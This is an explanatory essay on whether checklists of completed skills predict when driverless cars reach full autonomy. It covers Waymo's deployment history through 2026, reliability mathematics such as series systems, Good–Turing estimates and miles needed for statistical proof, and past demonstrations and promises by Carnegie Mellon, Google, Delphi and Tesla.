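# Do capability checklists predict time to full autonomy? The record of driverless cars and its lessons for AI agents

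## What full autonomy means and when driverless cars arrived

A driverless car does all the driving on public roads without anyone, on board or remote, having to be ready to take over immediately. Google began work on one in 2009, and the project became Waymo, a company under Google's parent Alphabet, in December 2016, according to *Waymo*, a history by X, the laboratory that started it. Over those years, developers and forecasters often judged how close such cars were by counting what the cars could already do: the share of miles they drove themselves, the situations they had mastered, and how rarely a person stepped in. People now count much the same things for AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to pursue a task over many steps without a person directing each one. These counts can be compared with a final result for cars, since the public can now ride in them, but not yet for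 agents. The date driverless cars arrived still depends a good deal on how one defines arrival.

### Levels and domains

The usual vocabulary comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) by SAE International, an engineering standards body. It sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). Level 1 assists with either steering or speed. At level 2 the car handles both together, but the driver must watch the road at all times. *Levels of Automation*, a carmakers' guide from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, gives the example of a traffic-jam assistant for freeways. From level 3 upward the system does all of the driving while it is on. A person may still have to take over at level 3, but a level 4 car must operate without that help, bringing itself to a safe stop if necessary.

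Cars at levels 4 and 5 need no driver. The levels differ in their operational design domain, which is the set of roads, areas, speeds, weather and hours in which the system is designed to work. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* describes it more simply as when and where a feature should function. A level 4 car is limited to such a domain, while a level 5 car can go wherever a competent human driver could. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), for example, has a map of Waymo's domain in the north of the state, with lighter shading for the territory that the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) added on 21 November 2025. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, classifies Waymo's system as level 4. "Full autonomy" may therefore mean that a car needs no driver within a mapped area, or that it needs no driver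 anywhere. Only the first is now on sale, in a number of cities.

SAE International assigns a level by the roles that a design gives the person and the system, regardless of what either does. A driver who ignores the road while cruise control is on still has the role of driver, and a level 4 system that drives badly is still level 4. Reaching level 4 therefore doesn't mean that a developer is four fifths of the way to full autonomy. Developers also don't have to go through the levels in order. According to X, Google's team first lent employees cars that could drive themselves on freeways, found that it could not rely on people to stay attentive and take back control at short notice, and went straight to developing a car with no driver.

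Two kinds of staff still work with these cars. A safety driver sits in a test vehicle, watches the system and takes over when needed. Remote assistants advise or unblock a driverless car from a distance without steering it continuously. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) summarises the state's 2026 rules, which set separate requirements for remote drivers and remote assistants. A car that occasionally gets advice is still driverless in the sense above, but one that someone steers from an office is not. Remote assistance is fairly routine. Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026), which analyses state data, reports 161,824 remote assistance stops in California in the third quarter of 2026, about four for every hundred rides.

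### Three ways of counting progress

A fractional progress claim states that a system has covered a given percentage of the way to a goal. For example, a hypothetical carmaker whose car drives 98 of every 100 miles by itself might call the job 98% done. Such percentages can change for reasons that have little to do with how well the car drives. In 2020, 5 to 10% of Waymo's rides were fully driverless, and on 8 October the company expected the share to be 100% in the near term. The increase reflected a temporary halt to rides with an employee in front, not a tenfold improvement in the cars. Waymo planned to resume those rides later in the year, after fitting barriers between the front and rear seats, and doing so would have lowered the share again.

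A component checklist names separate skills or features and ticks them off, or scores them, one by one. Waymo's *Accelerating the pace of learning*, a post on the company's 2016 test results, contains a good specimen: the cars could navigate construction zones, merge in rush-hour traffic, and cope with wrong-way drivers and with horses crossing the road. (Construction zones were on that list nearly ten years before California barred Waymo from its freeways, in November 2026, over repeated intrusions into them, as Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reported.)

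The same post gives Waymo's figures for the remaining measure, the disengagement rate. A disengagement occurs when a test vehicle leaves autonomous mode because the system failed or the safety driver judged a takeover necessary. Companies testing in California report disengagements to the state every year. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) accompanied a report covering more than 9 million test miles. Waymo's rate of safety-related disengagements fell from 0.8 per thousand miles in 2015 to 0.2 in 2016. Its reportable disengagements fell from 341 to 124 over the same period, although it drove 50% more miles in the state.

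None of these numbers predicts a date by itself. For that, someone has to state a threshold at which the car will be ready, show a trend that leads there, and name an outcome that others can check. The disengagement figures show how much hangs on the threshold. If a rate $r_0$ falls by a factor $k$ every year, it reaches a threshold $r^*$ after

$$t = \frac{\ln(r_0/r^*)}{\ln k}$$

years. Put in Waymo's 0.2 per thousand miles and its fourfold yearly improvement. If one disengagement per 100,000 miles is good enough, the car is ready in a little over two years. If the standard is one per million miles, the wait is nearly four. Waymo's post gave no threshold and no date, only optimism that the day was closer, so no later event could have counted against it. (Two annual figures are also a thin basis for a trend.)

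We check predictions against the driverless deployment date, which is the first day members of the public could take a driverless ride in a named place. In most cities, identifying that date takes some judgment.

### From one passenger to a public service

In October 2015 Steve Mahan, the retired director of a centre for blind people, rode through Austin, Texas, in Firefly, a small Google prototype with a top speed of 25 miles per hour (Waymo, 2020). The car had no steering wheel or pedals, so nobody inside could have taken over. The ride was driverless, but it was for one invited passenger. Waymo regards it as the first of its kind on public roads.

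Waymo then took on "early riders" around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2017. From the summer of 2019 it carried a few hundred of them without safety drivers, according to Bloomberg News' *Waymo begins fully driverless rides in Arizona* (2020). One could argue for 2019 as the deployment date because these were real customers, but they had signed non-disclosure agreements, so outsiders could not learn from them what the service was like. On 8 October 2020 Waymo opened driverless rides to existing members of its public service, who could bring guests and talk about the trip, and it admitted new customers over the following weeks. This date best fits the definition, though many people remained on a long waiting list for some time afterwards.

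Later cities went through similar stages. California's rules now require part of this sequence. A company must test with a safety driver and then without one before it applies to deploy, and light vehicles must cover 50,000 miles in each phase. Waymo adds its own stages, opening rides first to employees, then to invited members of the public, then to everyone. It began inviting riders in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando in February 2026, which brought it to ten metropolitan areas according to Waymo's *Ready to Ride* (2026). Waymo's news page records that rides opened to everyone in Dallas on 4 August and in Houston on 20 August. San Antonio followed on 14 October. San Diego and Tampa opened to everyone the same day, six weeks after their first invited riders, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). Invited riders are members of the public, so the earlier date counts as deployment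 in each case, though one could reasonably use the date when rides opened to everyone.

Other companies are harder to classify. Zoox, which Amazon owns, was giving free public rides on parts of the Las Vegas Strip by November 2025, according to Hoodline (2025). When the service opened, it ran only between five fixed stops, as EVMagz reported. Tesla was then running a service under the name Robotaxi, but with human drivers, according to eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides*. A service with Tesla's Cybercab was only scheduled to open to the public on 2 September 2026, according to Internet Info Agency's *Waymo Launches Paid Autonomous Ride Service in Three Cities* (2026). In China, the technology company Baidu announced in August 2022 that it had permits to charge for rides with nobody at the wheel in parts of Wuhan and Chongqing. Trucks need a different test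 because they don't carry members of the public. The American company Aurora announced in May 2025 that it had begun hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver, but within weeks it put an observer back in the front seat at the truck maker's request.

The dates for the remaining American milestones come from Waymo (2022) for San Francisco, ABC News for Los Angeles, Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025) for freeways, and Waymo's *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026) for the three cities that joined in September 2026.

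| Date | Event | Sense in which driverless cars had "arrived" | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | One passenger rides through Austin with no wheel or pedals in the car | Driverless operation, no service | Waymo; X |
| Summer 2019 | A few hundred chosen riders near Phoenix | Driverless operation, confidential trial | Bloomberg News |
| 8 October 2020 | Phoenix service opens to the public | First driverless deployment | Waymo |
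| August 2022 | Baidu receives permits in Wuhan and Chongqing | Permission for paid public rides in China | Baidu's announcement |
| By 16 December 2022 | Public rides in San Francisco | Deployment | Waymo |
| November 2024 | Los Angeles opens | Deployment, open to all | ABC News |
| May 2025 | Aurora announces driverless freight in Texas | Driverless operation without public riders | Aurora's announcement |
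| By November 2025 | Zoox on the Las Vegas Strip | Deployment in a very small domain | Hoodline |
| 12 November 2025 | Waymo adds freeways in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles | Wider domain, for some riders | Insurance Journal |
| February 2026 | Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando | Deployment, by invitation | Waymo |
| 1 September 2026 | Denver, San Diego and Tampa, making 14 Waymo cities | Deployment, by invitation | Waymo |
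| 2 September 2026 | Tesla's Cybercab service due to open | Scheduled date only | Internet Info Agency |
| 14 October 2026 | San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa | Open to all | Waymo |

A 2015 prediction that driverless cars would arrive within five years narrowly came true in Phoenix. It was about five years too early if it meant cars that could take the freeway, and about six years too early if it meant cars people could hail in Tampa. If it meant level 5, it still hasn't come true. These are all reasonable readings, so a forecaster who doesn't define "driverless cars" can nearly always find a definition that fits.

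### The size of the service in late 2026

Waymo expanded slowly at first and then quickly. Five years after its Phoenix launch, it was carrying riders in five cities, according to CBS News. It reached 14 cities on 1 September 2026, a figure also given by Compton (2026) in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, and 15 by mid-November. The count depends slightly on what is treated as a separate city. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, gives 13 metropolitan areas, 14 cities, and 15 if San José is counted separately from San Francisco.

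Herger relays a Bloomberg breakdown that adds up to at least 3,800 cars, with more than 1,200 around San Francisco and only dozens in each of the newest cities. The estimate of 4 million rides a month in Herger's title is probably too high. It is scaled up from 1.4 million monthly rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, but that looks like a mislabeled statewide figure, because the state data in Hubbard show 1,528,823 rides in all of California in September, a record month. California has somewhat more than half of the cars in the breakdown, so a national total of two to three million rides a month seems likelier, which agrees with the "over 500,000" a week that Internet Info Agency reported. By Waymo's own count, the cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026.

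The service areas in Bloomberg's breakdown total roughly 1,600 square miles, and Lambert (2026) reported the October additions in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*. Waymo's latest California filing suggests a larger area, listing 6,298 census tracts in 18 counties, up from 1,796 in five. Hubbard takes the new list as a statement of intent, because it matches the territory that regulators had just approved and the published data do not show where rides took place. Using the safer figure of 1,600 square miles, Waymo, the largest driverless service in the United States, covers about 1/2,000 of the country's land. That share understates how many Americans live within its service areas, which include some of the most densely populated places in the country, but it gives an idea of the distance between level 4 and level 5.

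## Why the share of skills completed says little about the time remaining

Suppose a developer divides driving into twenty skills, such as merging, reading traffic lights and getting through roadworks, and ticks off a skill once the car fails at it no more than once in 10 million miles. Nineteen skills pass, but the car fails at the twentieth once in 10,000 miles. The component checklist is 95% complete, but that figure doesn't show how long it will take to make the last skill 1,000 times more reliable.

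### One weak skill sets the rate for the whole car

The car's failure rate is the sum of the rates of its skills. Write $p_i$ for the chance per mile of a failure at skill $i$. If failures at different skills are independent, and any of them counts as a failure of the car, then the average distance between failures is

$$M = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i} = \frac{1}{19 \times 10^{-7} + 10^{-4}} \approx 9{,}800 \text{ miles.}$$

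That is almost exactly what the one bad skill would produce alone. Engineers call this a series system, meaning one that works only if every part works. The US Army Corps of Engineers' *ETL 1110-2-560* (2001), a technical letter on reliability, gives the same rule and adds that it holds regardless of the components' failure distributions. *How can you evaluate reliability from the "bottom-up"?*, from the American standards institute NIST, builds up the sum in two steps, first from the ways a component can fail to the component, then from the components to the system.

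Improving the nineteen good skills further would barely help. Making all of them perfect would increase the distance between failures by only 2%, to 10,000 miles, while bringing the bad skill up to their standard would increase it to 500,000 miles. The checklist identifies the right skill to work on but doesn't show how bad that skill is.

A second hypothetical car fails at each of the twenty skills once in 200,000 miles. It has passed none of them, so its checklist is at 0%. Yet it goes 10,000 miles between failures, slightly farther than the car at 95%.

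A developer may also tick off the weak skill by mistake if the test counts failures per attempt rather than per mile. Most people would say a car can handle roadworks if it gets through 99% of them. But if it meets roadworks every 100 miles, it fails there once every 10,000 miles. To fail only once every 10 million miles, it would have to get through 99.999% of them.

*What's Hard About Long Tails?*, an essay on problems where most of the value depends on rare cases, uses the example of a car that needs a human to prevent an accident on one trip in a hundred. Such a car has very little of the economic value of a driverless one, because nobody knows in advance which trip will need the human, so somebody has to sit at the wheel for all hundred.

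### From a failure rate to a date

A failure rate is a better starting point than a checklist, but as with Waymo's disengagements, a date also requires a threshold and a trend. The earlier formula for the wait is easier to use with a halving time. If the rate halves every $h$ months, the number of months it takes to fall from $r_0$ to the required $r^*$ is

$$t = h \log_2\!\left(\frac{r_0}{r^*}\right).$$

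A driverless car that goes 500 miles between failures must improve a thousandfold to reach 500,000 miles, which is about the average distance between crashes for conventional cars according to *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California*. Its failure rate would have to halve 9.97 times. That would take 16.6 years if the rate halved every 20 months, and 8.3 years if it halved every 10 months.

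Several human driving rates could serve as the required rate. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us* lists rough figures for American drivers, and the same car would take the following times to reach them.

| Required standard | Miles between events for human drivers | Halvings needed from 500 miles | Wait, halving every 20 months | Wait, halving every 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
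| Minor knock | 100,000 | 7.6 | 12.7 years | 6.4 years |
| Accident reported to an insurer | 250,000 | 9.0 | 14.9 years | 7.5 years |
| Accident reported to the police | 500,000 | 10.0 | 16.6 years | 8.3 years |
| Injury | 1.5 million | 11.6 | 19.3 years | 9.6 years |
| Death | 80 million | 17.3 | 28.8 years | 14.4 years |

A checklist score of 95% is compatible with every wait in the table, from six years to nearly twenty-nine, because a checklist includes no required rate or halving time.

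The calculation must also use the same kind of failure for the starting rate and the target. In the California accident study, test vehicles averaged 42,017 miles between crashes from September 2014 to March 2017. From there, the failure rate would have to halve fewer than four times to reach one failure per 500,000 miles, which would take about six years at 20 months per halving. But the most common crash was another driver hitting the test vehicle from behind, which may have little to do with the system's own mistakes, and safety drivers were on board to prevent other crashes. Forecasts for the same fleet can therefore differ by ten years depending on whether they start from disengagements or crashes.

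Every tenfold improvement takes 3.3 halvings of the failure rate, or five and a half years at the 20-month pace, whether the car is going from 500 miles between failures to 5,000 or from 50,000 to 500,000. (Andrej Karpathy, a former head of AI at Tesla, says each added "nine" of reliability, as in going from 99% to 99.9%, takes equal effort.) The share of miles driven without a failure is therefore misleading. At 500 miles between failures, the car already completes 99.8% of its miles without one, but it has made only 9 of the 19 halvings needed to go from one failure per mile to one per 500,000 miles.

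The halving time is the least certain part of this estimate, because it need not stay constant. Suppose half of today's failures come from problems whose failure rate halves every 10 months, and half from harder problems whose rate halves every 40. At first, total failures fall at a rate that would halve them every 16 months, so a forecaster who extends the trend expects the thousandfold improvement in 13 years. It actually takes 30, because after a few years the harder problems cause nearly all the remaining failures.

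### Situations that nobody has listed

A checklist can include stubborn problems that developers already know about, but it is unlikely to include every strange situation a car might encounter. Ed Olson, the chief executive of the driverless-vehicle company May Mobility, gives the example of a disco ball somewhere other than a dance floor (Tech Brew, 2026). Each of these situations, known collectively as the long tail, is rare, but there are so many that together they cause a substantial share of failures.

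It may seem impossible to estimate how often a car will meet something that nobody has seen before. There is, however, a well-established method, which Alan Turing developed while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War and his colleague I. J. Good published in 1953. Sort $n$ observations into kinds, count the kinds that occurred exactly once, and call that number $K_1$. The Good–Turing estimate is

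$$P(\text{the next observation is of a new kind}) \approx \frac{K_1}{n}.$$

If $n+1$ observations are put in random order, the last one is new when no other is of its kind. Every observation is equally likely to be last, so the chance that the last one is new equals the expected share of one-offs. Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian (2014), in *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts*, give this as an exact identity between averages. The estimate uses the $n$ observations in hand in place of $n+1$.

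Suppose a test fleet logs 10,000 odd situations in a million miles. They fall into 1,000 kinds, 500 of which came up only once. The chance that the next odd situation is of a new kind is about 500 in 10,000, or 5%. The fleet meets an odd situation every 100 miles on average, so it should expect a new kind about every 2,000 miles.

How quickly the chance of meeting a new kind falls depends on how common each kind is. If there were only 1,000 kinds, all equally common, the chance would fall exponentially, by a factor of ten about every 230,000 miles, and the fleet would soon have encountered them all.

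Under a power law, progress is far slower. Here the number of kinds with a probability above $x$ grows as $x^{-\alpha}$, for some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The number of kinds seen exactly once then grows as $n^{\alpha}$, a classical result that Ben-Hamou and colleagues restate. Dividing by $n$ gives

$$P(\text{new kind}) \propto n^{\alpha - 1}.$$

With $\alpha = 1/2$, the chance of meeting a new kind falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so cutting it tenfold takes 100 times as many miles. If the fleet meets a new kind every 2,000 miles after its first million miles, it would have to drive 100 million miles in total before the gap grew to 20,000 miles, and 10 billion before it grew to 200,000. With $\alpha = 3/4$, each tenfold cut would take 10,000 times as many miles.

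The fleet's operator can estimate $\alpha$ from the fleet's log, because it is roughly the share of known kinds that have come up only once. In this example that share is one half, which implies that the fleet would meet about 410 new kinds in its second million miles, after 1,000 in the first, even as a checklist of known kinds would look increasingly complete.

*On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) shows that under a power law the Good–Turing error shrinks slowly, at a rate of about $n^{-\alpha/2}$, though this is close to the best any estimator can achieve. With $\alpha = 1/2$, making the estimate ten times more precise takes 10,000 times more data. The method also assumes independent draws from a fixed distribution, but odd situations come in clusters (during a snowstorm or a marathon, for example), and a new city changes the mix of situations.

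Deciding what counts as a separate kind of situation is also difficult. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) estimates how much of a system's use falls in states with too few examples, including for wearable sensors that recognise what a person is doing. Splitting 14 activities in a public dataset by sensor tilt and movement intensity produced 78 states and raised the share of use in thinly covered states. With a still finer split, about 95% of use fell in states with fewer than five examples. The paper reports the same 95% for the diagnoses from 275 hospital admissions. That agreement means little, because almost everything looks rare when samples are small and categories are fine enough.

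Their breakdown of accuracy is more useful. Suppose a system has plenty of data for 95% of its uses and is right 99.9% of the time in those, but has little data for the other 5% and is right 60% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 97.9%, which looks respectable, but about 95% of its errors come from the uses with little data.

Software testers already use these methods. *STADS* (2018) applies Good–Turing to fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of generated inputs to see what breaks, and uses the estimate to bound the risk that an error remains after a clean run. Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, proposes something similar for cars in *Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* (2020). His proposal borrows from software reliability growth models, which track how quickly testers find bugs. Developers would measure how often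 they encounter surprises, meaning things the designers did not know they had to handle. Ordinary software bugs and many disengagements would not count. If surprises come every hour in testing, developers should expect them about every hour after launch. This only works if somebody is looking for surprises, including harmless ones.

### Proof by driving

Could a developer do without lists of any kind and simply drive until the record is convincing? In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, worked out how far that would be. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads over nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles. Imagine a driverless car that is exactly this dangerous. Its chance of getting through one mile without a death is $R = 1 - 1.09 \times 10^{-8}$, and its chance of getting through $n$ miles is $R^n$. To be 95% confident that a real car is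 no worse, the developer needs a run of death-free miles so long that the imaginary car would have only a 5% chance of matching it:

$$R^n = 0.05, \qquad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln R} \approx \frac{3.00}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles.}$$

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. The 3.00 in the numerator means that showing failures are at least a given distance apart requires driving three times that distance without one.

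This is the easiest version of the test. A single death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that the fleet would need 8.8 billion miles to measure the death rate to within 20%, and 11 billion to show that a car is safer than human drivers if its true death rate is 20% lower. Driving 11 billion miles would take the same 100 cars about 500 years. Crashes are much easier to study because they are more common than deaths. Driving 1.6 million miles without one is enough to show that the car crashes no more often than people do.

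The death rate that driverless cars are compared with also changes during testing. In the United States, it was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994. Merkel (2018) points out in *Software Reliability Growth Models Predict Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement Events* that a developer could hardly keep a car's software and hardware fixed for that long, and that, strictly speaking, the miles count only for the version that drove them.

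Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles almost equal Kalra and Paddock's minimum, but the company reached that total only in mid-2026, more than five years after it opened its Phoenix service to the public. Even the easiest form of statistical proof about deaths could only have come long after the event that forecasters wanted to predict, so Waymo must have based its decision to launch on other evidence.

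In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a set of slides for a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) asks what a developer would gain from a billion test miles, about 25 round trips on every road in the world. Suppose a car meets an unsafe surprise every million miles on average, or about 1,000 times in the test. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each turning up every 100 million miles, the developer sees each kind about ten times and can fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each turning up every 100 billion miles, the developer sees only 1% of them. Fixing all of those raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

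The total number of surprises is the same in both cases, so a failure rate measured before the repairs would not distinguish them. The Good–Turing count would, because the number of kinds of surprise seen exactly once would be practically zero with 100 kinds and about 990 with 100,000.

In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman concludes that a heavy tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety just by driving and fixing failures as they occur. A long record without incident does not rule this out. Nautilus' *Common Sense, the Turing Test, and the Quest for Real AI* illustrates the problem with a long-tailed collection of numbers, most of them well under 100. The average of the numbers drawn seems stable until, after a million draws, a single enormous number raises it to 10,000.

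Driverless services exist anyway, partly because companies found a way to lower the reliability required of the car itself. Koopman argues in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that the industry has tacitly given up on teaching cars every rare case and relies on remote assistants for the ones they can't handle. If a car recognises 99 of every 100 situations that would defeat it, and gets good help in time, it can be a hundred times less reliable by itself. By the time formula, that saves 6.6 halvings, or 11 years at 20 months each. But the saving depends on the car recognising when it needs help, and Koopman warns that machine learning tends to be overconfident in these situations.

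Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, think that the shape of the tail gets too much attention. The main problem, in their view, is that dangerous moments are rare, whatever their distribution, in a setting with an enormous number of variables. A neural network learns by averaging small corrections from many training examples, and most examples of ordinary driving teach it almost nothing about avoiding a crash. If a share $10^{-r}$ of the examples are safety-critical, the variance of the averaged correction is at least $10^r$ times what it would be with the critical examples alone. With one critical example in a million, that is a factor of at least a million. The proof assumes that ordinary examples cancel out on average and that corrections from critical examples are no larger than the rest, which is most plausible early in training. The usual methods for handling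 imbalanced data work for ratios of up to about 1,000 to 1, but in driving the ratio often exceeds a million to 1.

This is largely compatible with Koopman's view. How much a developer gains by fixing known surprises depends on how many kinds there are, and how much a network can learn from the data depends on how rare they are. Liu and Feng also note that a safer car produces fewer dangerous moments to learn from. If so, the halving time should get longer as the car improves, unless the developer finds rare cases elsewhere, such as in simulation.

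### When a checklist would predict well

A checklist would forecast the time remaining well if it were complete, a tick meant that a skill had reached the required reliability, the skills hardly affected one another, and the unticked skills were improving at a known rate.

A small operational design domain makes it easier to write a complete checklist. Zoox's first service in Las Vegas, which had five fixed stops, had far fewer situations to list than a service covering a whole city. Even there, a list of objects and skills leaves out combinations. Koopman gives the example of a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and go. If the person is a construction worker holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". The training data for any serious system will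 include people, poles and stop signs, but the right behaviour depends on how they are combined. Twenty skills make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and a checklist that tests each skill separately tests none of these combinations.

Combining skills also makes it unreliable to add up their failure rates, because the sum is right only if a failure at one skill is unrelated to the others. The National Academies' *Reliability Growth* (2015), a study of military equipment, describes traditional prediction methods that start from average failure rates for components and adjust them with independent factors for quality and operating conditions. It also reports that fixes made late in development often cause problems where parts connect, because engineers miss some of the effects of a change. A developer who fixes the twentieth skill may therefore damage one of the other nineteen.

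Testing whether a skill meets the required reliability is possible but laborious. By the rule of three, a developer who wants to show that a car gets through 99.999% of roadworks needs about 300,000 passes without a failure, and any substantial change to the software puts the result in doubt. Very few ticks on any checklist are backed by that much testing. To estimate the rate of progress, a developer would need dated failure rates for each unfinished skill, and would then have little use for the ticks.

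The argument from the tail assumes that developers fix rare cases one at a time, but learning systems needn't improve that way. Liu and Feng list better generalisation among the possible solutions. People learn to drive in less than a hundred hours, without practising for most of the unusual situations they will later meet, and large models trained on text and images can reason to some extent about things missing from their driving data. In Koopman's case of 100,000 kinds of surprise, fixing the 1% that turned up in testing gains almost nothing, but halving the car's chance of failing at every kind, seen or unseen, would double the distance between surprises to 2 million miles. Progress could then be much faster than the list of unsolved cases suggests.

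Koopman doubts that learning is that general in practice, and cites Waymo's trouble with school buses, where training aimed at one known problem did not reliably fix it. He suspects the cause is end-to-end learning, in which a developer trains the system as a whole instead of engineering its parts separately, but says this is still unclear. The example is evidence against the optimists' view but doesn't refute it, because a better general model might succeed where extra examples of school buses did not. The most informative figure would be how often each new version of the software fails in kinds of situations that no version has met before. If that failure rate halves at a steady pace, the time formula applies to the tail as well, and a forecaster can use it without a complete list.

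## Demonstrations, feature lists and announced dates

Developers seldom published how often their cars failed in new situations. The public mostly saw long drives, lists of features and promised dates, which we can now check against what happened. The table gives five scores based on such claims and shows how long after each one the public could ride in driverless cars. For the first three, the wait ends in October 2020, when Waymo opened its driverless service in Phoenix to the public. For Tesla, it ends in January 2026, when its own taxi service probably began carrying passengers with no employee in the car.

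| Case | What the score counted | Score | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon, July 1995 | Miles that a computer steered | 98.2% | 25 years |
| Google, mid-2010 | Chosen 100-mile routes finished without help | 10 of 10 | 10 years |
| Delphi, spring 2015 | Miles that a computer drove | 99% | 5.5 years |
| Tesla, February 2019 | Listed features available | 3 of 5 | 7 years |
| Tesla, September 2023 | Listed features available | 5 of 5 | 2.4 years |

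A high score did not mean a short wait for public service. Google's score of ten out of ten came ten years before public service, while Tesla's three out of five came seven years before. The two cross-country drives scored within a percentage point of each other, but the wait after one was nearly twenty years longer than the wait after the other.

### Two drives across America

On 23 July 1995 Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem of Carnegie Mellon University set off from Pittsburgh for San Diego in a minivan. A program called RALPH steered for 2,797 of the 2,849 miles, while the two men worked the throttle and brake. A camera below the mirror filmed the road, and RALPH worked out where the lane went from anything that ran along it, such as paint, kerbs, oil spots or ruts in snow. A motor then turned the steering wheel. The team had built the system in about four months for under $20,000. Jochem's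 account of the trip appears in *Back to the Future* (Crowe, 2015).

The 98.2% figure measures only steering, on a mostly highway route, and it doesn't show how many times RALPH failed. Carnegie Mellon University's *Look, Ma, No Hands* (2015) attributes the 52 miles that the researchers steered to newly paved roads without markings, low sun and shadows. RALPH would score 98.2% whether they took over 52 times for a mile each (about once every 55 miles) or 520 times for a tenth of a mile each (about once every five and a half miles).

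Twenty years later the supplier Delphi sent an Audi from San Francisco to New York, a trip of 3,400 miles, and said that the car drove itself 99% of the time. Fox Business' *Autonomous car completes 3,400-mile US road trip* describes two interventions, one in a construction zone where traffic was weaving around and one when the car would not move into a busy left lane. (One percent of the trip is 34 miles, which is a lot for two interventions, so people presumably also drove some stretches by choice.)

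A forecast made in 2015 from these two percentages alone would have been far too pessimistic. The human share of the miles had fallen from 1.8% to 1% in about twenty years, which is one halving every 23 years. At that pace a thousandfold improvement would take more than two centuries, but Waymo opened in Phoenix five and a half years later. The forecast would have failed because a percentage of miles doesn't measure how much of the driving a car does, and developers had spent the twenty years adding to that. RALPH kept a van in its lane, while Delphi's car also controlled its speed and got through traffic circles.

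Neither team treated its score as the share of the work completed. Pomerleau recalls that in 1995 the group thought fully autonomous driving was 10 to 20 years away. Delphi was bolder: in 2016, it and the Israeli company Mobileye promised a level 4 system for a variety of cars in 2019, but no carmaker sold one that year.

### Ten routes in California

In early 2009, Google's founders challenged their new self-driving team to have a car complete ten difficult routes in California, each about 100 miles long, without human intervention. Waymo's *In the driver's seat* records that the team finished the first by December 2009 and the last in mid-2010.

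A hundred miles without help sounds like strong evidence of reliability, but it depends on how many attempts the team had. If failures occur at random, once every $L$ miles on average, the chance of a clean run over 100 miles is $e^{-100/L}$. With up to $k$ attempts at each route, the chance of eventually completing all ten is

$$P = \left[1 - \left(1 - e^{-100/L}\right)^{k}\right]^{10}.$$

A car that fails on average once every 100 miles has a 37% chance of completing any one 100-mile route without a failure. With ten attempts at each route, it has a 90% chance of completing all ten. Waymo's account lists the ten successes but not the number of attempts, so the car may still have needed help about once every 100 miles.

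In the most favourable case, the car completed every route at the first attempt and so drove 1,000 miles without a failure. By the rule of three, this would show with 95% confidence that it averaged at least 333 miles between failures. American drivers average about 500,000 miles between police-reported accidents, which is 1,500 times as far. To match that, the car's failure rate would have to halve another ten or eleven times.

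Both calculations wrongly treat the routes as a fair sample of roads. A team that knows its route in advance can map it, pick a quiet hour, and fix whatever went wrong last time at a particular junction. Each fix raises the chance of success on that route, but one that works around Lake Tahoe may not work in Los Angeles. Ten routes are therefore better evidence than one, but they still cover only 1,000 miles of hand-picked road.

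The test did rule out a very unreliable car. A car that failed every ten miles on average would complete a 100-mile route about once in 22,000 attempts, more than any team would make. A demonstration like this can show that a task is possible and set a modest lower bound on the average distance between failures. Waymo now makes a similar point, that demonstration videos are fun to make but the real challenge is scaling up to millions of safe rides.

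### Tesla's list of features

In February 2019 Tesla was selling an option called Full Self-Driving Capability for $5,000 with a new car. Electrek's *Tesla says ‘Automatic driving on city streets’* (2019) gives the list that buyers saw. Three features were available: driving on a highway from on-ramp to off-ramp, parking, and coming to find the owner in a car park. Two more were due "later this year": responding to traffic lights and stop signs, and driving automatically on city streets.

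Electrek drew the natural conclusion from the list. It expected that owners would be able to travel from a parking lot to the other side of the country that year without moving the wheel, though they would have to keep watching the road. Tesla's small print was more careful. It made unsupervised use conditional on reliability far beyond that of human drivers, demonstrated over billions of miles, and on approval by regulators. Neither condition was on the list, and Tesla gave no failure rate to show how close it was to the first. (Owners later pooled their own counts of how often they had to intervene.)

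Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said he was certain the company would be "feature complete" in 2019. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported that July that Tesla still promised the city-driving update as soon as that year, which made industry executives and regulators uneasy. The traffic-light feature came in 2020, and Teslarati reported that Musk said in July 2020 that the last item was a few months away. By then Tesla had renamed that item from "Automatic driving on city streets" to "Autosteer on city streets", a smaller promise that made the list easier to complete.

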